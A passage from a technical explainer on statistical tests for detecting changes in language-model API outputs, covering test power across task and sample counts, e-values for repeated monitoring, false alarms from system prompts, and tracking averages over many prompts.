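In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often such a test succeeds. They gave models tasks with several equally suitable tools, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and recorded which tool each model chose. The kernel was 1 for two responses with the same tool choice on the same task, and 0 otherwise. The table shows how often the test told two different models apart, across 630 pairs of models at the 5% significance level.

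| Tasks | 5 samples per task | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 67% | 93% | 97% |
| 10 | 60% | 92% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 66% | 94% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 60 | 69% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

With 100 outputs per model, ten tasks with ten samples each did much better than twenty tasks with five. For estimating an average over prompts, however, a few samples from each of many prompts were best. With n samples per prompt, the noise in each prompt's MMD shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while adding prompts reduces noise only through averaging, so for a fixed total, fewer prompts with more samples should give more power, up to a point. This doesn't explain why going from 20 to 60 tasks helped so little with five samples each. Perhaps the additional tasks separated the models less well.

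Outputs from different models are easy to tell apart. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) looked for subtler changes, such as running the same model at lower numerical precision or adding a hidden watermark to its text. With ten samples for each of 25 prompts, a test that compared texts token by token had a median power of 77%.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used the energy distance between embeddings, with 800 short outputs in each round. Changes to the model, software and numerical precision triggered an alarm in the next round. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 rounds, or 14,400 outputs.

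Repeated testing needs a correction, since a daily test at the 5% level would give about 18 false alarms a year. Leshin and colleagues use *e-values*, numbers that are never negative and average at most 1 if nothing has changed. One way to make them from p-values is 1/(2√p), which turns 0.01 into 5 and 1 into 0.5. If the tests are independent and nothing has changed, the running product of the e-values has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. However, they compare every round with the same baseline, so the tests are not independent, and an unusual baseline could produce a long run of small p-values.

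A significant result shows that the outputs differ, but not why. When Wang and colleagues added a system prompt to an unchanged model, the test from Gao and colleagues reported a difference in 10 of 15 cases, and the test based on tool choices did so in one. These results correctly detect a change in the text, but they are false alarms for someone checking whether the provider has swapped the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also found large MMDs between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider. It is therefore worth measuring how much the outputs vary between ordinary days before treating a difference as important.

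To find out what changed, *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) has a language model read about 20 pairs of old and new outputs and describe the difference in a sentence. The paper then tests whether the description distinguishes old from new outputs on prompts the language model has not seen.

### One prompt or many

From an alarm on one prompt, a monitor can conclude only that the prompt deserves another check. Tracking many prompts supports conclusions about the model as a whole, but not about any single answer. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that a similar test on incoming queries is meant to judge a whole window of traffic, not to pick out one abnormal item.

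A monitor can detect a much smaller shift in the average over many prompts than in a single prompt. Suppose it draws ten samples per prompt each week, with the earlier standard deviation of 0.064. For one prompt, the true mean cosine would have to shift by 0.25 for an 80% chance of detection, which is more than the range of the two-behaviour example. For the average over 200 fixed prompts, a shift of 0.018 gives the same chance.

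A serious change in a few prompts can also be hard to see in the average. If the true mean cosine falls from 0.9 to 0.5 for two prompts out of 200, the average falls by only 0.004. Each prompt's contribution to the test statistic indicates which prompts to examine, although with ten samples most of the large contributions may be noise.

Dispersion is also a poor way to track how often a model fabricates. In the example with 10,000 prompts, doubling the share of bad answers from 1% to 2% raises the expected number of alarms from 520 to 539, while chance alone makes the count vary by about 22. Detecting the doubling with 80% probability would take about 200,000 prompts a week. If people could label answers reliably, checking about 2,300 randomly chosen ones a week would work as well.
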